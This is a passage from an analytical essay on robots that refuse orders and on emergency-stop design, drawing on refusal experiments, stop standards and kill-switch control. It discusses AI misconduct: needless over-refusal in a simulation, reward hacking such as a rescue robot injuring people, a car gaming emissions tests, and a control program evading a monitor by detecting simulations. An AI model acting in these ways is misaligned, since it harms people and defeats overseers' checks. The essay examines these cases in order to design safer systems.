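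The robot knocked down the yellow and blue towers without complaint. When a student told it to knock down the red one, it objected that it had just built that tower. After the second order, it said it had worked hard on the tower. After the third, it begged, knelt and made sobbing noises with its head in its hands. After the fourth, it walked slowly to the tower and knocked it over. An experimenter controlled the robot from outside the room, so the robot made no moral decision of its own.

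| Version | Students | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|
| No protest | 10 | 0 |
| Protest, first experiment | 10 | 4 |
| Protest, second experiment | 13 | 8, one of whom never tried to topple it |
| Later repeat, spoken protest | 21 | 8 |
| Later repeat, written protest | 21 | 11 |

For the first experiment, Briggs and Scheutz report a *p*-value of 0.4334, which would mean that chance could easily explain the difference. This must be a misprint for 0.0433, the value their test gives for four students out of ten against none out of ten. Even the correct value is only just below the usual limit of 0.05, and the test counted only differences in the expected direction. The second experiment and the later repeat make the effect more credible, but neither included a new group without a protest, so the comparison still depends on the ten students in the original one.

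Briggs and colleagues reviewed the whole series and report that roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of refusals. This happened even when a different robot had built the tower or when the robot was not humanoid.

Some students also spared the tower when the robot couldn't speak. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz repeated the experiment with 42 students, half of whom read the protests on a laptop and saw a crying emoticon instead of hearing sobs. They conclude that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, but more students spared the tower after a written protest. With so few students, the difference could easily be chance. The result is still useful for a factory arm, which can't make humanlike gestures of distress but may well have a screen.

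A robot's protest may only delay an order. In the repeat, 29 students sent the robot to another tower after a protest, but 13 of them later had it knock down the red one. A supervisor who drops an order may likewise give it again an hour later.

The protest made students uncomfortable. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their comfort in ordering the robot to destroy the red tower at 5.0 on average, compared with 8.5 when the robot obeyed without protest. But among those who faced the protest, Briggs and Scheutz found no significant difference in comfort between students who spared the tower and students who didn't. In the second experiment, however, the students who forced the robot to obey were more inclined to think that somebody was controlling it remotely. This was true, but they answered the question afterwards and may have adopted the belief to feel better about what they had done.

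Students also rated the protesting robot's comprehension at 7.9 out of 9, against 4.1 for the obedient one, although an experimenter was listening to the commands in both cases. This could be dangerous in a factory, where a supervisor who hears a robot arm protest once may assume that it recognizes danger in general. One sensible objection is poor evidence of what a robot will do next, as shown by the language models that refused in writing but obeyed with a robot arm.

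The robot in these experiments tried to protect a tower of cans by appealing to feelings it didn't have. One student wrote afterwards about being more open to "robotic emotional manipulation" than expected. When a robot arm refuses an order because it could injure someone's hand, it should cite that danger instead, which is a much better argument. Crying may be unnecessary anyway, since in the written version ten of the eleven students who explained why they had spared the tower mentioned the robot's reluctance, and only one mentioned its crying posture. A manufacturer that taught robots to cry to protect workers' fingers could also use crying to sell maintenance contracts or to discourage people from switching the robots off.

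### How to word a refusal

Politeness researchers use the word "face" for people's desire to have their wishes respected and to be thought well of. A refusal on moral grounds threatens a person's face because it implies that they shouldn't have asked. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) suspected that this threat should be proportional to the seriousness of the request, so that a robot responds mildly to a trivial wrong and more harshly to a theft.

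The researchers tested this with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students to play Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other then asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper either asks whether the student is sure about asking this or rebukes the student by calling the request wrong. The researchers recruited 60 Americans online, excluded two who failed an attention check, and showed the remaining 58 all four combinations of request and reply.

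| Request | Reply: a question | Reply: a rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | About right | Much too harsh, and the robot becomes less likeable |
| A look in the wallet | Probably not harsh enough | About right |

The strength of the evidence for these results varies widely. Jackson and colleagues measured it with Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under its rival. The factor was about 89,000 for the rebuke being too harsh for the hint and 96 for the drop in likeability. It was under 3 for the question being too soft for the wallet, and for each of the two combinations that seemed about right. The study therefore gives a strong reason not to scold people over small things, but only a weak reason to be stern about serious ones.

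Jackson and colleagues recommend that designers who are unsure choose the milder wording. This is good advice for a care robot whose resident asks for a second dessert against her diet plan, because a rebuke from a machine she depends on would be rude and hard to escape. It is less convincing for the robot arm. Whether the supervisor likes the arm doesn't affect the safety of the second worker's fingers, and if the arm only asks the supervisor whether he is sure, he can say yes. The participants judged how the reply sounded, but the experiment didn't measure whether a rebuke would have made the student give up.

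Status may change the result too. Viewers thought that the student had only slightly more authority than Pepper, whereas a supervisor has considerable authority over the work and may have two subordinates listening. A public rebuke could make him more stubborn. Politeness norms also depend on gender, so *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020) examines how gender affects the way people perceive a robot's refusal.

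Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot should also consider whether the person knew that the order was wrong, and how certain the robot is that it has understood the situation. It can then choose whether to criticize the action or the person. The supervisor may not have seen the second worker's hand. If the arm tells him that it is staying slow because a hand is 30 cm from the part, it blames nobody and gives him something he can check. If he answers that he knows about the hand, the arm can be firmer.

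### When a question sounds like consent

A robot can give the wrong impression before it has made any moral decision. Software for spoken dialogue often asks for clarification as soon as it detects an ambiguous instruction. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, warn that this can bypass the robot's moral reasoning. Suppose an apprentice and the second worker are both reaching into the arm's space, and the supervisor orders the arm not to slow down for "her". The arm asks which of the two women he means. It is only asking about a pronoun, but everyone who hears the question will infer that the arm is willing to keep its speed up next to one of them.

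In Jackson and Williams's experiments, questions of this kind misrepresented the robot's moral intentions and weakened people's perception of the relevant norms, so that the wrong act seemed more permissible once the robot had asked about it. According to Briggs and colleagues, this may affect bystanders as well as the person giving the order. The finding concerns norms in that situation and doesn't show that a supervisor who hears such a question will become careless elsewhere.

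Pepper's question about the wallet had no such effect. Viewers' opinions on whether Pepper could permissibly look inside depended on the request, not on Pepper's reply. Jackson and colleagues think this is because neither reply suggested that Pepper would eventually comply. A robot can therefore safely ask whether it should do something, or ask about a fact that decides the matter, such as whether a toaster is unplugged. But if it asks which harmful thing to do, it seems to have agreed to do one of them.

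*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) proposes that a robot should reason morally about every possible meaning of an instruction before it responds. In the example, the arm would check what would happen if "her" meant the second worker or the apprentice. Full speed would endanger either, so the arm would refuse without asking which one the supervisor meant. If the apprentice were standing behind a guard, the arm could offer to ignore her and still slow down for the second worker. This is a sensible change, and it adds little work when there are two meanings to check. It won't help if the robot has missed the meaning the supervisor intended.

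### A simulation of trust and refusal

Experiments with people are slow, so simulations are a useful supplement. Kuzmenko and Shvai published theirs in December 2025 as the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, or EED Gym. A simulated person gives the robot orders, some of them dangerous, and the robot receives an imperfect estimate of the risk. It has seven possible responses:

1. Obey.
2. Refuse without a reason.
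3. Refuse with a neutral explanation.
4. Refuse with an explanation that expresses concern.
5. Refuse and offer a safer alternative.
6. Ask for clarification.
7. Propose an alternative without refusing first.

The simulated person's trust then rises or falls. To decide by how much, Kuzmenko and Shvai had 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, read ten short scenarios and rate a robot's response to each on seven-point scales. The robot obeyed, refused and expressed concern, or refused and offered an alternative. Average trust was 2.84 for obeying, 6.11 for refusing with concern and 6.20 for refusing with an alternative. The participants thought offering an alternative was the safest response and expressing concern was the most empathetic.

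Every order in the ten scenarios was dangerous, and it is not surprising that people trust a robot more when it refuses to do something obviously unsafe. The participants never rated a robot that refused a harmless order, which is the case that matters most for over-refusal. They also did not rate a refusal without a reason or a request for clarification.

The simulation has the same gap. Its formula raises trust after a safe outcome or an explanation and lowers it after a violation, but deducts nothing for a needless refusal. A simple program that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed limit made 10.6 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified. A robot trained by trial and error made 19.2, 78% of them justified. The trained robot therefore made about four needless refusals per episode, compared with about one for the simple program. Yet it earned a trust score of 0.98 out of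 1, while the simple program earned only 0.26.

The trained robot was much safer, which explains part of the difference. Harm followed 0.5% of the dangerous orders it received, compared with 25.8% for the simple program and 70.2% for a robot that always obeyed. But it is hard to believe that a fitter would trust an arm almost completely while it kept refusing harmless orders, even if it explained itself nicely. Kuzmenko and Shvai treat a trust level of about 0.7 as balanced, so 0.98 is too much trust by their own standard.

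They also compared four training methods, first with the kinds of simulated people the robots had trained with, then with unfamiliar ones under harder conditions, such as noisier risk estimates. "Harm" in the table is the share of dangerous orders that the robot obeyed and that led to an actual violation.

| Training method | Harm, familiar people | Refusals per episode | Harm, unfamiliar people | Refusals per episode |
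|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.7% | 14.2 | 9.9% | 27.9 |
| With a memory of earlier events | 1.9% | 16.6 | 11.4% | 25.5 |
| Unsafe options blocked | 1.3% | 15.6 | 8.3% | 31.2 |
| With a limit on violations | 1.5% | 16.9 | 8.9% | 30.1 |

With unfamiliar people, all four robots refused at least one and a half times as often but still did about six times as much harm, because they were refusing the wrong orders. Blocking the option to obey led to the least harm in both settings. It did not quite eliminate unsafe compliance, although Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their abstract that it did. The robot's risk estimate is imperfect, so a block that relies on it will presumably miss some dangerous orders.

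When the ordinary robot could no longer ask questions or propose alternatives, harm among familiar people rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and the score that combines missed and needless refusals fell from 0.81 to 0.46 (1 is perfect). However, questions always reduced uncertainty by design, so the experiment couldn't show how often a busy supervisor gives a useful answer.

The contradiction over whether a higher refusal threshold means more refusals or fewer also affects these scores. The Kuzmenko and Shvai project page lists the paper as accepted at a 2026 conference on human-robot interaction but doesn't resolve the contradiction. Until the code does, the simple program's explicit rule that a higher threshold means fewer refusals is the better guide. The benchmark uses the same threshold to label each refusal as justified or needless, so a simulated person's mood can change whether a refusal counts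 as a mistake.

### Who gets the blame?

Jackson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people blamed robots in much the same way as they blame one another. Their own video study adds a little evidence about how people judge the person giving the order. Participants' ratings of how serious the student's wrongdoing was depended on what the student had asked for, not on whether Pepper replied with a rebuke or a polite question. But Pepper refused in all four combinations of request and reply, so the study couldn't show whether people would blame the student less if the robot had obeyed.

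Kuzmenko and Shvai did include obedience in their study. They asked participants to rate how much blame there would be if something went wrong, then fitted a formula that predicts blame from the robot's response and the level of risk. But a single rating can't show how people would divide the blame between a robot and a supervisor, and the formula wasn't used to train the robots.

A theory by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which Briggs and colleagues summarize, gives a clearer prediction. People first ask whether somebody caused the harm. If that person acted intentionally, how much people blame them depends on how good their reasons were. If the harm was unintentional, people blame the person only if they had a duty to prevent it and could have done so.

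Suppose the arm speeds up as ordered and breaks the second worker's fingers. The supervisor didn't intend the injury, but he had a duty to prevent it and could have done so by not giving the order. On this theory, people should hardly blame an arm that cannot refuse orders, because it had no way to prevent the injury. The ability to refuse would give the arm a way to prevent it and so make the robot a more plausible scapegoat, which is what critics of moral machines fear. People could still blame the supervisor heavily, because they can blame two parties for the same injury without dividing a fixed amount of blame between them. Researchers could test this by describing the same accident with each kind of arm and asking separately how much people blame the robot, the supervisor and the manufacturer.

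Briggs and colleagues want robots to use Malle's theory themselves. Before refusing, a robot would estimate how much blame it would deserve for obeying, how much the person deserves for giving the order, how much of the person's blame to express, and how much blame it would receive for refusing. These estimates could help it word its refusal. But the blame it expects for refusing should not influence whether it refuses, because a robot that was often blamed for refusing would learn to let people get hurt.

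### Would co-workers react in the same way?

None of these experiments took place in a factory or a care home. The students with the cans were about 20 years old, and the online participants had little experience with robots. No participant had an ongoing working relationship with the robot. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge a robot differently when they read about it, watch it on video or stand in front of it. Somebody who reads that a robot won't carry an overloaded crate loses nothing by approving of the refusal, whereas a real supervisor may lose a delivery slot. Kuzmenko and Shvai plan to continue with videos, robots that a person secretly controls, and small trials with physical robots.

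People may react differently once a robot has refused many times. The surprise of a first refusal may explain much of the hesitation over the red tower. By the two-hundredth refusal, people may ignore the robot, particularly if it often mistakes gloves for hands. If it is usually right, they may instead come to rely on it, as a blind person relies on a good guide dog.

A better test would put a robot arm into a working assembly cell for several weeks. The arm would object when a hand was near and, at a rate set by the researchers, when nothing was there. The researchers would count how often supervisors checked for a hand, repeated the order or looked for an override. The arm would have to stay within the contact limits at every speed, so that a supervisor who wrongly ignored an objection couldn't hurt anybody.

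## What does an abrupt shutdown do?

A supervisor who can't resolve a robot arm's objection can still press the stop button. Whether this injures anyone depends on the type of stop the button triggers and what the arm is doing at the time.

### Protective stops, emergency stops and remote disabling

People use "kill switch" for mechanisms that work quite differently, and a robot also has ways of stopping that nobody would call a kill switch.

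| | Who or what triggers it | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | The robot's safety system, for example because a person has come too close | The robot can continue once the cause has gone |
| Emergency stop | A person, by hand | Somebody resets the button, then restarts the robot separately |
| Ordinary switching off | A person or the program, for example at the end of a shift | With a normal start |
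| Remote disabling | Somebody who may be far away, through a network | Whoever withdrew permission has to restore it |

The emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop, at any time and in every operating mode, and that the stop override everything else the machine is doing. After a stop, no start command from the machine's program or a supervisor at a screen works until somebody deliberately unlatches the button. Unlatching must not itself restart the machine, so a restart takes a second action.

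An emergency stop's override must not impair other protective functions, and ISO gives fire suppression and the release of trapped people as examples. Each button stops only a defined section of machinery, called its span of control. If the fitter's button stops the arm but not the conveyor that feeds it, parts keep arriving at the stationary gripper.

Bendel and colleagues list three ways for a worker to stop an industrial co-robot quickly: an emergency switch, a button on a display and a voice command. ISO 13850 defines an emergency stop device as one that people operate by hand, so a voice command doesn't qualify as one. Excluding it is sensible because noise and poor speech recognition can make voice control unreliable, as Bendel and colleagues found with the care robot Lio. A voice command is still useful as an ordinary stop.

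An ordinary stop usually gives the robot time to finish its movement, put the part down and park. According to the drive manufacturer Kollmorgen's guide *Stop and emergency stop function*, even this stop must take priority over start commands, and resetting it must not create a hazard.

Remote disabling is harder to design, because the person who triggers it may not be able to see the robot. A manufacturer might disable an arm over a software fault while the fitter is working on the part. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes the withdrawal of a robot's authority from a fault or a hazard. There may be no danger at the bench when the authority ends, but stopping halfway through a movement can create a new risk. Gill-Lakhowal therefore wants engineers to define approved ways of ending each action, then withdraw authority at random points in tests and compare what the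 robot does with the plan. An approved ending for the arm might be to lower the part onto the bench, open the gripper once the bench carries the weight, and accept no new task.

### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. In Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a cobot manufacturer applies them to its arms:

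- Category 0: the system cuts the power at once.
- Category 1: the robot brakes in a controlled way, and the system cuts the power once it has stopped.
- Category 2: the robot brakes in a controlled way, and the power stays on.

ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, also rules out category 2 for shutting down when there is danger. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so a fault in the control system could set the arm moving again. Protective stops, however, can leave the power on. In a monitored standstill, for example, the motors hold the arm in place, and the safety system cuts the power if the arm moves.

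A Category 0 stop works even if the arm's program has crashed, because it doesn't rely on the program. But the motors can no longer steer the arm, so it may leave its planned path while its brakes bring it to a halt. A machine without brakes coasts, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from a manual for its drives, warns people to stay out of the machine's area until it has stopped.

Category 1 allows a gentler stop, in which the motors can lower the part before the power goes off. However, the controlled braking may fail, and Schneider Electric describes it as not safety-relevant, so people should rely only on the power cut that follows. In wenglor's description, the power goes off after a delay. A longer delay gives the arm more time to put the part down, but it also gives a faulty arm more time to hit somebody. For example, if the delay is 0.5 s and the controlled braking fails completely,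 an arm moving at 1.0 m/s travels half a metre before it loses power.

### When losing power is dangerous

Many robot arms have brakes that engage when the power fails, so the arm itself stays up. The gripper may not. If it needs power to stay closed, it opens when somebody presses the button, and the part falls 1.2 m to the floor. Ignoring air resistance, its speed on landing is

*v* = √(2*gh*) = √(2 × 9.81 × 1.2) ≈ 4.9 m/s

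and its energy is

*E* = *mgh* = 3 × 9.81 × 1.2 ≈ 35 joules.

The fall takes about half a second, which gives the fitter hardly any time to react. The toecaps of European safety shoes must withstand an impact of 200 joules, so the fitter's toes would probably be all right. A hand under the part is much more vulnerable. The contact limits for co-robots allow only about 0.5 joules for a hand resting on a fixture, and the part reaches that energy after falling less than 2 cm.

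Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must not create additional hazards. ISO notes that brakes and magnetic chucks, which hold workpieces by magnetism, may have to keep working after the stop. Suction grippers need the same precaution because they can lose their hold when the pump stops. Lio can carry a suction gripper in place of its standard gripper.

An integrator can also choose a gripper that stays closed without power, held by a spring or a self-locking screw. Because this gripper would keep holding a trapped finger as well as the part, it needs a manual release that a person can reach while supporting the part with the other arm.

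A stop can also prolong an injury. If the arm has pinned the fitter's hand against a fixture, cutting the power locks the brakes while the hand is still under pressure. To lift the arm with its motors, a helper must first unlatch the button, restart the arm and give it the right command. Releasing the brakes by hand is quicker, provided somebody supports the arm.

ISO 13850 permits designers to make the emergency stop reverse the robot's movement, but it contains no rules for doing so. Backing away a few centimetres would free a hand that the arm had just pressed against the fixture. But if the gripper had closed on the fitter's sleeve, the same movement would drag the fitter along.

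An abrupt shutdown is more dangerous when a robot is lifting a patient. Bendel and colleagues consider today's co-robots too light and weak to move a patient to another bed, so this would take a larger machine. If it were holding a 70 kg patient half a metre above the mattress and its arms went limp, the fall would release about 340 joules, roughly ten times as much as the falling part, and the patient might have brittle bones. If brakes held the arms in place instead, she would hang there until somebody got her down.

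The robot is in a safe state only when the patient is lying on the bed. Engineers can build a lift that a carer can lower slowly without power, but they have to plan for this from the start. Bendel and colleagues also suggest temporarily anchoring a care robot to the floor while it helps somebody sit up or change beds. An emergency stop must not release this anchor.

Trials in care homes provide little evidence about any of this. Lio has an emergency button, but no patient or carer pressed it in the trials that Bendel and colleagues describe, and those trials left out feeding, washing and dressing. Nobody has tested what happens when somebody presses the button while a patient is leaning on the robot.

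### Robots that fall over

A robot arm bolted to a bench or a robot on a wide, heavy base stays upright without power. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so a category 0 stop can make it fall. If an 80 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 630 joules, roughly 18 times as much as the metal part.

Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, states that some humanoid robots weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). Michele Silva, who works for a safety engineering firm, told the reporter that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers said they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. This is limited evidence of safety, because humanoids are only beginning to enter workplaces, and those that the manufacturer Agility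 has installed at a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

Manufacturers are trying different solutions. Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). Its founder says that if a knee joint stops responding, for example, the robot tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. The collapse releases as much energy as a fall, but close to the robot's own feet. This would protect someone standing a metre and a half away better than someone holding the other end of a part. Another company, Dexmate, replaces the legs with a low wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics.

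A category 1 stop would let a walking robot sit or kneel before losing power. But if somebody stops the robot because its balance control has failed, it may not be able to kneel. ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and a manufacturer might claim this exemption for a robot that falls when it stops. The claim would be weak because such a robot can also injure people with its arms, which a stop can prevent.

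Existing ISO standards do not adequately cover these robots in factories. The proposal for a new standard, available from the British trade association MTA, points out that ISO 10218 omits the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and that the standard for personal care robots does not apply to industry.

According to ISO's *Robotics*, the official summary of the draft, the new ISO 25785-1 project covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots can have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ISO has started consulting its committee on a draft, and DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

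The schedule is fairly quick for standards work. Carole Franklin of the American automation association A3 said that ISO approved the project in May 2025, that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and that they hoped to publish in about May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*, 2026).

Even then, the standard will leave a good deal open. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 will cover integrating it into a workplace. The draft applies only where public access is restricted or prohibited, so it won't cover a robot walking around a care home. ISO refers people to other standards for such places, including ISO 13482 for personal care robots. In the meantime, any factory that puts a balancing robot next to its workers has to decide for itself what the stop button should do.

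### Is the red button too late?

Even a well-designed stop works only after somebody notices the danger. In *The "big red button" is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz criticize proposals that focus on preventing an AI system from interfering with its off switch. They accept for the sake of argument that the switch works, but object that nobody has said how people would recognize in time that they should use it, or how much risk would justify a shutdown.

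The distances at the assembly bench support them. Suppose the fitter needs one second to realize that the arm is going the wrong way and hit the button. At 1.0 m/s, the arm travels a metre before it begins to react. If it needs another 0.25 m to react and brake, as in the earlier separation example, the total is 1.25 m. A protective stop would need only the 0.25 m.

Some failures give people no reason to press the button. Arnold and Scheutz describe a self-driving car that gradually "unlearns" how to recognize pedestrians waiting at junctions, because recognizing them makes it slow down. Its passengers would notice only that they were arriving earlier. They also cite Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to reduce their emissions when they detected a test. The cars did harm on ordinary journeys, when nothing seemed wrong.

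Arnold and Scheutz would prefer robots with explicit principles that engineers can verify in advance. Since they don't expect all manufacturers to build such robots, they propose an "ethical core" that tests any control program, even one whose inner workings nobody can inspect:

1. At irregular intervals, the core creates a simulation that matches what the robot's sensors are currently detecting.
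2. It copies the control program and runs the copy in the simulation, while the original continues to run the real robot.
3. It presents the copy with a morally difficult situation for which it already has the right answer.
4. If the copy passes, the core shuts the copy down and the robot carries on.
5. If the copy fails, a small shutdown program takes over the real robot, brings it into a stable position and switches it off.

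The control program runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, so it should have no access to the core. It also shouldn't be able to distinguish a test from ordinary work, or it might behave well only in tests. One example is a rescue robot that earns rewards for reporting injured people and learns to injure healthy ones so it can report them. In the simulation, its copy could do this without hurting anybody, and the core would then shut down the real robot.

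For the robot arm, the core could test the copy by repeating the supervisor's order with the second worker's hand at many distances. This could reveal that the arm had learned from hurried crews to keep moving when somebody reached in. A stop button would not reveal this until the arm came too close to someone.

But the ethical core is a design, and Arnold and Scheutz report no experiment with it. They acknowledge that passing a test doesn't guarantee good conduct and that realistic scenarios are hard to produce. Somebody also has to supply the right answers, so the core is little help in cases where people disagree. It can miss hardware faults, because a simulated gripper doesn't wear out unless somebody has programmed it to. And if the core tests the arm once an hour, a fault that develops just after a test can go undetected for almost an hour.

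Arnold and Scheutz also argue that cheating would be difficult, because generating a moral problem together with its solution is computationally easy, but finding the solution to a given problem is hard. A control program might still cheat by recognizing a simulation from something trivial, such as a camera image with too little noise, and switching to cautious behaviour without solving the moral problem.

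The main reason to keep a simple stop is that the robot's judgement may have failed, and the software that checks it may fail too. A fitter standing next to a robot arm that is moving the wrong way needs a button that works regardless of what either program does. Ideally, the button acts on the motors' power supply through separate hardware, so that neither a bad moral rule nor a hacked planner can block it.

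Arnold and Scheutz don't reject this. They want the button to be "just one form of back-up". ISO likewise treats the emergency stop on ordinary machinery as a complementary measure that must not replace guards or other safety functions. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where designers should put their effort. A company that relied on the fitter's reflexes instead of separation monitoring would go against both.

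### What the stop must do

ISO 13850 also requires that people be able to decide to press the button without considering the consequences. The second worker shouldn't have to remember, while the arm is swinging towards her, that the gripper might drop 3 kg on the fitter. This rule is demanding for co-robots because the designer has to consider that risk beforehand, and the answer depends on the robot.

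| Co-robot | What its emergency stop must do |
|---|---|
| Arm fixed to a bench | Halt the joints, keep hold of the part without power, and leave a manual release for anybody trapped |
| Mobile care robot such as Lio | Halt the wheels and arm, keep hold of its load, and let staff move its 75 kg out of a doorway |
| Robot that lifts patients | Keep the patient supported, and let a carer lower her without power |
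| Walking robot | Halt the arms at once, keep balancing until the robot has sat or knelt down, and then cut the power |

A robot arm can meet this requirement with fairly ordinary equipment, such as joint brakes, a gripper that stays closed without power and a release that the workers have practised using. The button can stay simple and the arm doesn't need moral judgement about how to stop, because the integrator weighed the risk to the fitter's feet against the risk to the second worker's hand when choosing the gripper.

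A walking robot can't yet meet the requirement reliably. If its balance control has failed, anybody who presses the button has to consider who is standing next to the robot, which the ISO requirement is meant to avoid. Until manufacturers solve this, whenever the robot is on its feet, people should stay out of the area it could fall into, which rules out working right beside it.

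## Who should control the kill switch?

Bendel asked who or what may press a robot's emergency stop, and under what circumstances. His question covers the powers to stop a robot, restart it, and take it out of use for good. The same party need not have all three, because a needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, but somebody can lose a hand in a careless restart.

### Anyone within reach

The second worker will probably notice first that the arm is coming too close to her. If she can hit a button herself, she needs about a second. If she has to call a trained operator, who looks up, works out what she means and reaches for a panel, it might take four seconds. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s could travel three more metres in the extra time, so it would hit her long before the operator pressed anything.

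The person with the kill switch will sometimes stop the arm needlessly. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a needless stop costs ten euros in lost work and an injury costs 20,000 euros. Pressing the button is then worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing an injury. Somebody who feels threatened by a robot arm can reasonably believe the chance is higher. This calculation assumes that the stop itself hurts nobody, which the designer must ensure.

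European law also favours giving the nearest person control of the stop. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires emergency stop devices that people can clearly identify and see, and quickly reach. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. The fitter can therefore stop an arm that the supervisor is operating.

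But the regulation mainly governs how manufacturers design machines, and it does not give the second worker a right to press the button. An employer could put up a sign reserving the button for the fitter. Workplace rules should prohibit such a sign, because the fitter may be the person who is trapped.

The main disadvantage of letting anyone use the kill switch is misuse. A visitor's child may press the red button on a robot in a hospital corridor, and a worker who wants a break may press the one at the workbench. A raised collar around the button prevents accidental presses. A locked cover would prevent more misuse, but it would also keep workers from using the button when they need it.

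### The button that nobody pressed

Anyone can in principle operate Lio's emergency button, which nobody pressed in the two small studies that Bendel and colleagues describe.

In the first study, 18 people at two Swiss homes met Lio in a common room and did a few tasks with it, such as teaching it to recognize an object and ordering it to pick the object up from the floor. An interviewer and an assistant were present, and a technician sat behind the participants and steered the robot when it drove. The second study involved eight people at a retirement home in Berlin and a Swiss rehabilitation clinic. The manufacturer, F&P Robotics, ran the study, and one of its employees accompanied the robot to start its functions and fix any faults.

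Zero presses among 26 people is weak evidence. Even if one person in ten would normally press the button in such a session, there would be a 6% chance that none of the 26 did. The participants also had little reason to press it, because the tasks were harmless and a technician was ready to step in. So the studies can't show whether a frightened resident alone with Lio at night would find the button and use it.

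The words "in principle" matter too, because people in wheelchairs had trouble reaching Lio's arm. One of them had to stand up to answer its questions, found this uncomfortable and eventually broke off the interaction. As a safety measure, the company did not let the arm extend beyond the robot's base, which also made the controls hard to reach. Bendel and colleagues conclude that users should be able to operate such controls by moving only an arm. An emergency button should meet at least the same standard.

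One solution is a wireless button on the wheelchair or on a cord around the resident's neck. Under the Machinery Regulation, a failed wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, so Lio would probably have to stop whenever it lost the signal. In an old building with thick walls, that could happen many times a day. A resident who can't use her arms would need a different device, such as a switch that she operates with her head or breath, as on some powered wheelchairs.

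For a resident, stopping the robot can also be a way of refusing care. If a future robot is washing her and she presses the button, she may be afraid of an injury, or she may not want a machine to wash her. Either reason is enough to stop the robot, and staff should ask her before they restart it, even if they can see that nothing is wrong with it.

A resident with dementia might press the robot's stop button ten times in a morning, and the robot might be carrying her neighbour's tablets. A nurse would then have to fetch the tablets, and the home might stop sending the robot down that corridor. Disabling the button would save the nurse the trouble, but the resident would then be unable to stop a 75 kg machine.

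### Operators and employers

A trained operator knows more than a bystander about which movements are normal, where the brake release is and what will happen to the part. This is why F&P Robotics arranges training for the staff who work with Lio. But one nurse may look after a whole floor at night, and someone who has watched a reliable machine for weeks is likely to pay less attention to it. The operator's knowledge is more useful for deciding whether a robot can safely restart than for reacting within a second.

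The supervisor is less suited than the fitter to control the kill switch, because he may be further away and he gains from keeping the arm moving. Letting him stop the arm does no harm, but he shouldn't be able to prevent others from stopping it.

An employer can usually discourage stops without openly prohibiting them. It can put the button somewhere awkward, publish a monthly ranking of who interrupted production most often, or make the person who pressed the button stay late to clear the backlog. The fitter would soon learn to hesitate. The European Union requires certain machines to be able to record safety-related decisions and interventions in their software, but only so that manufacturers can prove to an authority that a machine meets the rules. A company that searched these records for workers who stop the arm too often would be using them for a different purpose.

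The employer may also decide whether there is a button at all. This is one of the issues in a lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* summarizes Gruendel's allegations. He says Figure had no formal safety procedures or system for reporting incidents when he joined. He claims that in tests in July 2025, a robot struck with 20 times the force at which people feel pain and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing next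 to it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door.

Gruendel says he then pressed for an emergency stop to protect employees working near the robots, and that Figure at first cooperated but later more or less abandoned the effort. According to DDG, a law firm, he had recommended in writing that Figure maintain a certified emergency-stop system. Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025 and, according to the complaint, cited a "change in direction". The company says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that it will discredit his claims in court.

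Gruendel's complaint gives only his side of a dispute over his dismissal. A jury could find that Figure punished him for his warnings without establishing how dangerous the robots were. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, also reports an allegation that the company "gutted" its safety plan in the month it closed a large investment round. If Gruendel's account is true, the people standing next to the robots depended on a safety measure that executives could drop while they had strong financial reasons to move quickly.

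European law treats a company that builds machinery for its own use as a manufacturer, so the company has to meet the same safety requirements as one that sells machines. Machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories are exempt. A robotics company might try to claim this exemption for its prototypes, but employees working next to a prototype need a stop button at least as much as factory workers do.

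### The manufacturer's remote link

A manufacturer can see patterns that no single factory can. If the same software fault has made 12 robot arms in eight countries move unexpectedly, the manufacturer may be the only party that knows the fitter's robot could do the same. Disabling the whole fleet could then prevent injuries that nobody at the bench has reason to expect.

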